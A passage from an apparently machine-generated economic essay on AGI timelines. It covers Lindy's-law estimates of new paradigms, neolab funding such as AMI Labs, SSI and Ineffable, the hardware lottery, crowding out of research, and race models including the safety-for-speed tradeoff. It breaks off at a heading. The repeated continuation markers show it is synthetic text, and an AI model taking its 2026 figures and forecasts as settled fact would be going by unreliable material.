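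## Funding for neglected approaches, and the objection that big money narrows research

Most of the research described so far improves language models. If AGI needs a different method, investment also has to help researchers find it. iXBT's *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which summarizes an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists abilities that language models may lack: continual learning, modeling the surrounding world, making decisions and forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether improved versions of present designs could acquire them.

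Investors now also fund alternatives to language models, but companies spend far more on language models. Some critics think this spending has slowed the search for alternatives by drawing away researchers and computing power.

### How long a new paradigm might take

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm, or basic approach to building AI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if the last advance of a given size came *T* years ago, the median wait for the next one is *T* years, and it has a 25 percent chance of coming within *T*/3 years.

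Both figures follow from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the whole gap lasts *G* years, the fraction that has already passed, *T*/*G*, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is at most *w* years if *T*/*G* is at least *T*/(*T* + *w*), so

P(wait ≤ w) = w / (T + w)

Setting *w* to *T* gives one half, and setting it to *T*/3 gives one quarter.

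| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| As large as deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

The row that applies depends on where language models went wrong. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models, which points to the first row. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which is closer to the second row. Alexander emphasizes the 25 percent column, since three to five years is about as long as many people expect AGI to take without any new paradigm. But the same formula gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years, depending on the row, so it also supports the view that AGI may be far away.

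Alexander lists six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. In 1968 the rule would have given a median wait of one year for the next landmark, but it took 42. In 2009 the rule would have given a median wait of 42 years, but modern deep learning arrived the next year.

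These misses don't refute the rule, but the hits don't support it either. The median is too short during the first half of any gap and too long during the second, so it is too short exactly half the time, as a median should be, whether the gap lasts two years or two hundred. Every possible history would pass this test, so the actual history can't confirm the rule.

The shrinking gaps between entries on the list are weaker evidence than they appear that advances come faster when there is more money. The last four gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, but the last two entries modify Transformer models, so they are smaller advances than the earlier ones. The list also leaves out older work of similar importance. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, became widely known in 1986, and the LSTM followed in 1997. Adding both would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19, 11 and 13 years.

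The list shows one seven-year gap between advances as large as the Transformer, and nine years have passed since the latest. Spending on AI grew enormously during those nine years. If such advances come at random, seven years apart on average, the chance of waiting nine years without one is 28 percent (e^(−9/7)). If money had doubled their rate, the chance would be only 8 percent. This is weak evidence that money has not doubled the rate, and weaker still because the seven-year average comes from a single gap. Alexander offers another explanation for the wait, which is that frontier developers have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving.

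Alexander accepts that new ideas may get harder to find, but argues that fields usually gain enough researchers to keep the gaps between advances about constant. The equation for research progress implies something similar for ordinary improvements in methods. If that also holds for new paradigms, investment may do more to keep the wait for the next one from getting longer than to shorten it. Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon add to it.

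AGI might also need more than one advance. If advances come at random and nine years apart on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 43 percent, but of at least two only 11 percent.

### From a new idea to a large model

Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. Estimates of training compute support him, at least on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If an H100 performs about 10^18 FLOP an hour, 100,000 of them could do that much computation in roughly eight days. Several developers have many more chips than that.

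The first large model built with a new method would take longer, because developers would have to learn how to train it. After the Transformer, they took five years to learn from Chinchilla how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. They could now do such experiments much faster, but some could not start until others had finished.

Alexander expects that if scaling stops working, developers will spend a few months trying out proposals "that they already have lying around". This works only if somebody has developed such proposals far enough to test, and neolabs are now raising money to develop them.

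### How much money neolabs have

The Economist counted 29 neolabs that researchers had started over two years, which together had raised $23 billion (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, 2026). Fewer than 35 percent sold anything, and slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

Other counts are higher, mainly because they include more companies. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab* puts the total at more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion. Radical has invested in several of them. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports that another investor, Leonis Capital, counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. All three counts average between $0.8 billion and $1 billion per company.

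Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are spending about $2 billion a day, by their own forecasts for 2026. The $23 billion in The Economist's count would cover less than 12 days of that spending. It is 6 percent of the $376.1 billion in cash that the four companies spent on capital projects in 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*.

But a fairer comparison for the neolabs' funding is a frontier developer's research budget. OpenAI projected spending about $9 billion on experiments and training compute in 2025. The 29 neolabs together raised about $11.5 billion a year over two years. That is enough for research on the scale of a frontier developer's, although the money is divided among them and they haven't spent all of it. Some of them also build language models by familiar methods. Radical estimates that neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, while established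 frontier developers have raised nearly $400 billion.

A few billion dollars was once enough to reach the frontier. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. The leading companies have much more computing power now, so a neolab with the same sum starts much further behind.

### Four bets

LeCun left Meta to build what he calls world models, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). A world model predicts how a situation will change, including how the system's own actions would change it. A robot could use one to compare plans before it moves. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

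The idea is much older than language models. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and Jürgen Schmidhuber was using neural networks to predict an agent's surroundings by 1990. LeCun published his own version in 2022. *ARYA* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival design, describes the six parts of LeCun's version. They set goals, interpret what the system perceives, predict future states, evaluate outcomes, propose actions, and store short-term memory.

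LeCun's method for training the predictor is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network converts the current image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a later image. A third learns to predict the second list from the first. Because the system predicts these summaries instead of the image itself, it doesn't have to predict irrelevant details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. However, the networks can learn to turn every scene into the same numbers, and then the predictions are always correct but contain no information about the scene.

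*LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a stable way to train a JEPA directly from pixels. It came out in the same month AMI raised its money, so that money probably did little to produce it. In 2025, Meta researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan a robot arm's movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen in training. This is a good result for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple.

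David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, started Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Frontier developers already use reinforcement learning, but on models that have first learned from human text. Silver wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience. Reinforcement learning goes back to psychologists' experiments on reward and punishment, and computer scientists such as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it into a branch of AI in the 1980s.

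The best-known evidence for Silver's approach is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using records of human games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the much more complicated video game StarCraft II in 2019, but it began by imitating human players. Three people who worked on AlphaStar with Silver have joined him at Ineffable. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play it millions of times. Ineffable would need similar conditions for scientific or business problems, where trying an idea can take months and people may disagree about whether it worked.

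Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has the most money of the four, about $8 billion, including $5 billion that Nvidia invested in July 2026. It has no product but expects its computing power to grow tenfold within a year, as Dina reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, has said only that he has some promising ideas to investigate. In a 2025 interview he emphasized that models generalize much worse than people do. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that Nvidia will get access to SSI's work, but outsiders cannot tell which older idea SSI is reviving, if any.

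Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab that wants models to learn from far less data, raised $1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and parts of words. Since the child learns from about 150,000 times less language, a much more efficient method must be possible, although children also learn from sight, touch and conversation.

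Flapping Airplanes draws on an older source of inspiration, the brain. Radical Ventures classifies it among the companies working on energy-based models, which compare whole candidate answers and search for the one that best satisfies a set of constraints. John Hopfield's networks of 1982 were an early example. The technical work the company has described publicly is different. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* reports that it is developing a "megakernel", a single GPU program that does work usually divided among many smaller ones, so that the chip is idle less often. This could make the company's experiments cheaper, but it could also make language models cheaper, so part of the money for an alternative may end up helping the dominant approach.

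### When neolabs might reach the frontier

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, predicts when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. FutureSearch also worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. FutureSearch defines a frontier model as one in the top five on a recognized index or, if the company doesn't release its models, one that reporting and independent experts credibly place at that level.

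| Neolab | Power capacity at the end of 2028, median forecast (gigawatts) | First frontier model, median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 | April 2031 | November 2027 – July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 | October 2031 | June 2028 – never |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 | January 2032 | July 2028 – June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 | October 2036 | August 2029 – never |
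| Discovery Loop | 0.21 | January 2038 | June 2029 – never |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 | June 2039 | September 2030 – never |

OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than twice the highest figure in the table. FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will probably build superintelligence before any neolab can seriously compete with them. It argues that people who invest in neolabs must expect language models to stop improving. That doesn't quite follow, because an investor could also profit if a larger company bought a neolab for its staff or one useful idea. Radical thinks an outcome like this is the most likely.

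The forecasts depend heavily on how FutureSearch defines success. AMI isn't trying to build a text model, so it might make a major discovery without appearing on a leaderboard, as FutureSearch points out. A neolab also doesn't have to reach the frontier to bring AGI closer. If it published a better method, or its researchers moved to a larger company, a developer with enough chips could use the method within months.

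### What came before the money in 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in a contest for recognizing objects in photographs. Their system, AlexNet, failed to include the right answer among its first five guesses for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. Most researchers in the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

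Large investment in neural networks came after this result. The main ideas dated from the 1980s and had been out of fashion for much of the time since. A small group of researchers kept working on them, partly with a modest grant from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research that began in 2004. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. In 2013 Google paid a reported $44 million for the three researchers' new company, and Facebook hired LeCun to lead an AI laboratory. A year later Google bought DeepMind for several hundred million dollars.

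Other investments did come first, although neural networks were not their main purpose. Nvidia had spent years improving its chips for video games, and in 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use those chips for other calculations. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who now runs the neolab World Labs, had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of millions of labeled photographs used in the contest. Some companies were already interested in neural networks. In 2012 Google trained a large one on 16,000 processor cores, but a year later Stanford researchers trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

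More money might have brought the AlexNet breakthrough sooner. The two graphics cards used for AlexNet could have done at most about 1.5 × 10^18 calculations during training. ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the American government bought in the 1990s for about $50 million, could do roughly 10^12 a second by 1997, so it could have matched that total in about 17 days. A rich investor who believed in neural networks could have tried something like AlexNet 15 years earlier. But there was no dataset like ImageNet to train it on, and the team would have needed many runs to find a design that worked.

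The case therefore gives mixed support to the argument for investment. Large sums did not produce the idea, and the people who had it needed very little money. But for years they lacked cheap computing power and data, both of which money can buy. Today's neolabs have plenty of computing power. At $2 per GPU-hour, AMI's $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year. That could help a great deal if somebody already has the idea for a new paradigm but has never been able to test it properly, though it may not help much if nobody has had the idea yet.

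The Transformer, by contrast, was introduced by eight researchers, most of them at Google, after companies had begun to invest heavily in deep learning. Their largest model took only three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. Money mattered less for that training run than for paying researchers who were free to try something new.

### The hardware lottery

Alexander assumes that existing computing power would work well for a new paradigm. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* gives a reason for doubt. An idea wins the lottery if it happens to suit the available chips and software, even if another idea would be better with different equipment. Hooker, who was then at Google, gives the example of neural networks, which need huge numbers of simple calculations done at the same time. Ordinary processors did this slowly, and before GPUs were available, researchers came to think the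 ideas themselves were at fault.

Today the same effect favors Transformers. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and chipmakers have designed their products to do this as fast as possible. Suppose a new method needs only a tenth as many calculations as a Transformer but uses 2 percent of a chip's capacity where the Transformer uses 40 percent. It would take twice as long to train, and a company that compared the two on its own machines would reject the better method.

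Investment strengthens this effect because every new data center full of such chips makes switching more expensive. Neolabs' funding sources may strengthen it too. Nvidia is the most active strategic investor in companies that build models, according to Radical Ventures, and computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's budget. Researchers who depend on Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to look for methods that run well on them.

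Better software can reduce the disadvantage. Flapping Airplanes writes its own programs for Nvidia's chips, and other companies could do the same for unusual methods. It's also unclear how many good ideas have failed because they didn't suit the available chips. Researchers can test most methods on a small scale even with badly suited chips, so they should still notice a method with a very large advantage, unless that advantage appears only in large models.

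### Has spending on language models crowded out other research?

Crowding out happens when one use of money or talent leaves less for another. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, said in a June 2024 interview that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that leading developers had stopped publishing their best research and that excitement about language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

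The first reason is well supported. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. But nobody can check the figure of five to ten years, because nobody knows what researchers would have discovered otherwise. Developers have also made rapid progress on his own puzzles with methods built on top of language models, which counts against that figure.

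Sutskever has made a milder version of the same complaint. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* cites his view that AI is returning to an "age of research" after a period of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In the same interview, he said scaling had left little room for other ideas and the field now had more companies than ideas. He has an interest in this view because he heads a company that sells investors on research instead of scale. But he also helped develop AlexNet and the early GPT models, so he knows both kinds of work well.

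David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argues in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that the rush into language models may make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. He says AI companies offer students so much that few can justify finishing a PhD. Inside those companies, people have to show results within one to three years, and corporate politics favors popular ideas over unusual ones. If AGI turns out to need new science, he writes, concentrating so much on one approach "will have been a mistake".

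Cahn also thought that progress had tapered off, which later results contradict. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on that claim, since a company can improve its products quickly and still neglect research that takes ten years.

AI talent was moving into industry long before ChatGPT. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that 21 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 percent in 2020. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Spending on language models may have strengthened the shift in talent, but it can't have started a shift that was already so far along in 2020.

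*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, measured the variety of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic papers and were more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

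Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers from across science and found in 2021 that when a field publishes more papers a year, citations concentrate on already famous work and new papers rarely become central. This suggests that the number of researchers can itself be a problem. If AI follows this pattern, Alexander may be wrong to expect that hiring more researchers will keep the gaps between major advances constant.

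None of this shows that money has delayed AGI. Researchers might concentrate on deep learning because it works best. The amount of work on other approaches can also grow while its share of the field falls. If that share fell from 80 to 40 percent while the field tripled, the amount would still grow by half. Money crowds out other approaches, in the sense that matters here, only if the amount of work on them falls, or at least grows more slowly than it would have otherwise. Klinger and colleagues' data also end before the language model boom. Newer studies of publications would miss much of what companies do, because companies now keep more of their work secret.

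### Who still pays for other approaches

The growth of neolabs is the most direct answer to the objection. After years of scaling, investors decided that other approaches were undervalued and funded them with sums that universities can rarely match. Cahn's firm has invested in Flapping Airplanes and Ineffable. Hooker helped start Adaption Labs, which works on models that keep learning after training, and Chollet has started a neolab too. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He believes language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence.

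The success of language models also made this money available. Investors saw OpenAI and Anthropic grow from research groups into very valuable companies, and hope to find the next one. If language models had disappointed them, they might have stopped funding AI research of every kind.

But neolabs add to the shortage of academic researchers. Mint reports that their recruiting frenzy is drawing promising students away from universities. Ben Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, took leave from his PhD program at Stanford to run it. Students who move may get far more computing power, but they may drop a promising idea if they have to produce a marketable result before the next funding round. 新浪科技 describes Leonis Capital's conclusion that valuations often work like bids for famous researchers. If so, some of the money only raises the price of hiring them.

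Large developers also explore other approaches. Meta paid for LeCun's work on JEPA for years, and DeepMind paid for AlphaZero. In 2025, Google DeepMind showed Genie 3, a world model that generates an environment people can move around in, and an experimental language model that refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing word by word. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of neolabs and similar companies who came from DeepMind, so the developers trained many of the people who now pursue alternatives. But LeCun and Silver both left to concentrate on their ideas, which may mean that their employers would not give those ideas enough support.

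Developers also have commercial reasons to put off some kinds of research. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives continual learning as an example. If each customer's copy of a model learned on the job, the customer would have to start over whenever the developer released a new version. As long as new versions appear every few months, the benefit may not be worth the trouble.

Some universities still compete. In November 2026, an institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, a world model that anyone can use and modify, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). But the university is unusually well funded, so PAN 2 is weak evidence of what an ordinary computer science department can do.

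The line between neglected and dominant approaches is also not always clear. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a world model for images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The model is a Transformer, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute. Investment in language models paid for much of the knowledge and equipment behind it. The money spent on scaling has helped to prepare for AGI if the method that leads there is similarly close to today's, but much less of it will have been useful if that method has to be as different as deep learning was from earlier AI.

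### Data that could settle the question

Yearly totals could measure crowding out, which shares of published papers can't. Researchers would need to know how many people work on approaches other than language models, how much computing power they use, and how both numbers have changed since about 2015. Developers have most of this information but publish almost none of it. Even a rough breakdown of their research compute by type of project would show whether exploratory work has grown along with the total.

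Researchers couldn't tell from totals alone what would have happened with less investment. To estimate that, they could compare university groups that lost a leading member to industry with similar groups that didn't, and follow both the remaining students and the person who left. If the people who left kept exploring new methods and their old groups recovered, the moves probably did little harm. Governments could also study programs that give academics free computing power. If a program has more good proposals than it can support, it could choose among them by lottery and check after several years whether the winners produced more new methods than the other applicants.

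The most useful test for the neolabs is to compare their methods with a Transformer at several sizes, using the same data and computing power. If the advantage of a world model or a more data-efficient method grew with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, developers would have good reason to invest in it long before it reached the frontier. AMI can publish such comparisons if its methods work. SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders may not learn whether its $8 billion has produced a new paradigm until the company or an investor tells them.

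## Competition between AI developers

Neolabs also hope to build AGI, but most of the competition is still between a few frontier developers. The argument for investment depends on the assumption that competition makes each developer go faster than it would alone. Economists have studied similar races since the 1970s, mostly between companies competing for a patent.

### How the number of companies affects the wait

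Suppose that *n* companies each have a chance *h* of reaching AGI in any year, and that they succeed or fail independently. The expected wait for the first success is then

expected wait = 1 / (n × h)

If *h* is 5 percent, one company would take 20 years on average, two would take 10, and five would take 4. Adding a second company saves 10 years, but going from five companies to ten saves only 2.

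Adding companies saves less time if they all try the same approach. Suppose 80 percent of each company's chance comes from discoveries that all of them would make at the same moment. Extra companies then add only to the other 20 percent, so *n* companies that each have a chance *h* per year have a combined chance of *h* × (0.8 + 0.2*n*) per year.

Companies may also have to split a fixed supply of chips or researchers. Suppose a company with a share *x* of the chips has a chance of *h* × *x*^γ of reaching AGI in a given period. Then *n* equal companies have a combined chance of *h* × *n*^(1−γ). When γ is 1, half the chips give half the chance, so the number of companies makes no difference. When γ is 0.5, returns diminish, and spreading the chips across more companies raises the combined chance. When γ is 1.5, returns increase, perhaps because the decisive training run needs more chips than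 any one company has, and each new company makes the expected wait for AGI longer.

| Companies | Independent | 80 percent overlap | Fixed chips, γ = 0.5 | Fixed chips, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 14 | 28 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 63 |

Over several years, investment makes the fixed-supply columns less relevant, because it pays for new chip factories and the training of more researchers. It doesn't reduce overlap between developers unless some of the money funds different ideas.

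The formula also assumes that a company that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than when it started. If progress accumulates, the number of companies matters much less. If each company needed 8 to 12 years, with every length in that range equally likely, one company would take 10 years on average and the fastest of five would take 8.7. Four extra companies would save 16 months, compared with 16 years under the first formula.

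### Why rivals may spend too much

Competition can also lead each company to spend more, which raises *h*. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that companies racing for a prize may spend more than is best for them as a group. A company that speeds up gains partly by making success come sooner, which benefits the group, but also by taking a share of the prize from its rivals, which does not.

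In present value, a company's expected winnings are

h × V / (r + H)

where *h* is its own chance per year, *V* the prize, *r* the discount rate and *H* the combined chance of all the companies. Take two companies with a 5 percent chance each, a prize of $100 billion and a discount rate of 5 percent. Each company's expected winnings are $33.3 billion. If one of them raises its chance to 6 percent, its winnings rise by $4.2 billion, and its rival's fall by $2.1 billion. The first company would therefore pay up to $4.2 billion for an improvement that is worth $2.1 billion to the two together.

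In Loury's model, companies pay for their research at the start. Each new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, so each company invests less, although the first success still comes sooner. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde instead assumed that companies keep paying until one of them wins. In their model, a new rival makes each company spend at a higher rate. AI developers pay in both ways, since they or their suppliers buy data centers in advance, while the developers pay salaries month by month.

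Spending that is excessive for the companies may still be good for everyone else if AGI brings public benefits that its developer can't charge for, but it may be even worse for them than for the companies if haste causes accidents whose damage the companies don't pay for.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that the market is no longer winner-take-all if the best model's edge over the others has really shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent. These percentages mean little in themselves because the index they are based on, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has no natural zero. If customers can choose among several models of similar quality, leading for a few weeks is worth little. But AGI could be worth much more than any one model, especially if the first company to automate its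 research then extended its lead.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues compared British companies' patents between 1973 and 1994 with how competitive their industries were. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower where competition was very weak or very strong.

Their explanation is that competition has opposite effects on close rivals and on companies that are far behind. Two companies with equally good products earn little when they compete on price, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A company that is far behind would earn only the thin profits of a crowded market if it caught up, so it may stop trying. As competition increases, the first effect dominates initially, then the second. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so the pattern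 may not be universal.

The leading AI developers are close rivals, so this theory predicts that competition will make them innovate more. But their profits are already thin. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion of it on inference compute. The remaining $2 billion was much less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months.

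The comparison is rough because much of the research behind GPT-5 also helped later models, and some of it began earlier. A model that loses money can still attract customers and investors. But a developer that can't raise new money has to recover its costs from customers, which is harder when its models stay ahead of competitors' models only briefly. Competition among frontier developers therefore depends on investors who will accept losses for now.

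### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which safety precautions slow teams down. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

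If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety level is

safety = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team could win by taking fewer, and would prefer that to losing.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
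| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A small lead is therefore dangerous in this model, and having more teams usually makes the lead smaller. Teams also take more risks when they know one another's capabilities.

The teams meet only once, can't make agreements and lose speed with every precaution, so the percentages are not forecasts. In reality, some precautions help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes what he calls a race to the top. When people choose Anthropic over other employers because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those employers why. He reports that the employers then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that competition can produce a race to the bottom, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

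### What changes of lead show

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead then changed 17 times by June 2026. The median leading model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

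In some of these changes, a company may have just replaced its own older model with a new one. Globaia, a data-visualization group that uses the same index, counts only 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one developer to another. Other changes may be too small to measure reliably. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 by 144.6 to 142.7, but their 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's table overlap.

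A ranking based on users' votes has the same problem. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the order has changed dozens of times in three years. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) notes that the difference between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant.

Frequent changes in which company leads don't show that progress is faster. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. One company could produce that rise alone, without losing the lead, by releasing two models a year that each improve the top score by 7 points. Several companies could produce the same rise by taking turns to improve it by 2 points every seven or eight weeks, in which case the lead would change seven times a year.

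Epoch AI found that the annual improvement in AI models' scores nearly doubled, from about 8 points before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 two months earlier, so the timing fits the idea that competition speeds progress, but it also roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models. Since September 2024, models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year, although the same companies were competing to build them. This suggests that reasoning mattered more than the number of rivals, though developers also put less work into models without it.

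OpenAI was developing the method behind its reasoning models before it lost the lead. Reuters described an early version of the project in November 2023, when GPT-4 was still ahead of every other model. Competition probably did more to spread the method than to prompt its development. Within six months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released their own.

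Companies behind the leaders are also close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points, so either it moved faster in 2026 or the two averages measure the lag differently. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

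### What executives do about their rivals

Several executives have said they spend so much because they fear falling behind. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would be worse off if it were too slow and superintelligence came early. Both men were defending their budgets, and both companies had other uses for the chips. Demand for cloud computing would justify part of the spending even without a race.

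Fear of bankruptcy limits how much compute an AI company will buy, even if it expects powerful AI soon. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little compute for a company that expects powerful AI within a few years. Amodei answered that a company that bought as much as its forecasts justified could go bankrupt if its revenue grew a year later than expected.

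Companies' reactions to rivals' releases are better evidence of competitive pressure than their general explanations. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had an advanced chatbot but had not offered it to the public. Within five months, Google had released a chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later.

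In both cases, competition clearly made a company act faster. It is less clear that competition made companies develop new capabilities sooner, because Google already had its chatbot and OpenAI could not have developed GPT-5.2 from nothing in ten days. The argument about investment is about when a capability first exists, so earlier releases matter mainly if they bring in money or information for the next model.

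### Secrecy, duplicated work and products

Competition also gives companies a reason to hide what they learn. Suppose five developers each make ten discoveries a year, and every discovery makes training 3 percent more efficient. A developer that uses only its own discoveries becomes 1.3 times as efficient in a year (1.03^10). If all 50 discoveries were different and the developers shared them, each would become 4.4 times as efficient (1.03^50). If all five made the same ten discoveries, sharing them would add nothing, but four-fifths of the work would have been unnecessary.

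The loss is probably between these extremes. Secrets spread when employees change companies, and the short lag of open-weight models suggests that few secrets last long. The rapid spread of reasoning models also shows that a company can learn a lot just by seeing that a rival has succeeded. But failed experiments usually stay secret, and since experiments cost far more than final training runs, developers may be paying several times over to learn about the same failures.

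Some duplication of work among developers is useful. If one developer makes a mistake in a large training run or goes bankrupt, others can continue. Separate teams that start with the same idea may also find different ways to improve it.

Secrecy also slows safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the evaluators are getting less than that, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

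Commercial pressure may also affect which research developers choose to do. A developer that could lose the lead in seven weeks has reason to prefer work that will improve its next release. During OpenAI's code red, managers moved people to the main product because a rival had gotten ahead. But the projects they put off were mostly other products, so this is weak evidence that basic research suffers.

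### The pauses of 2026

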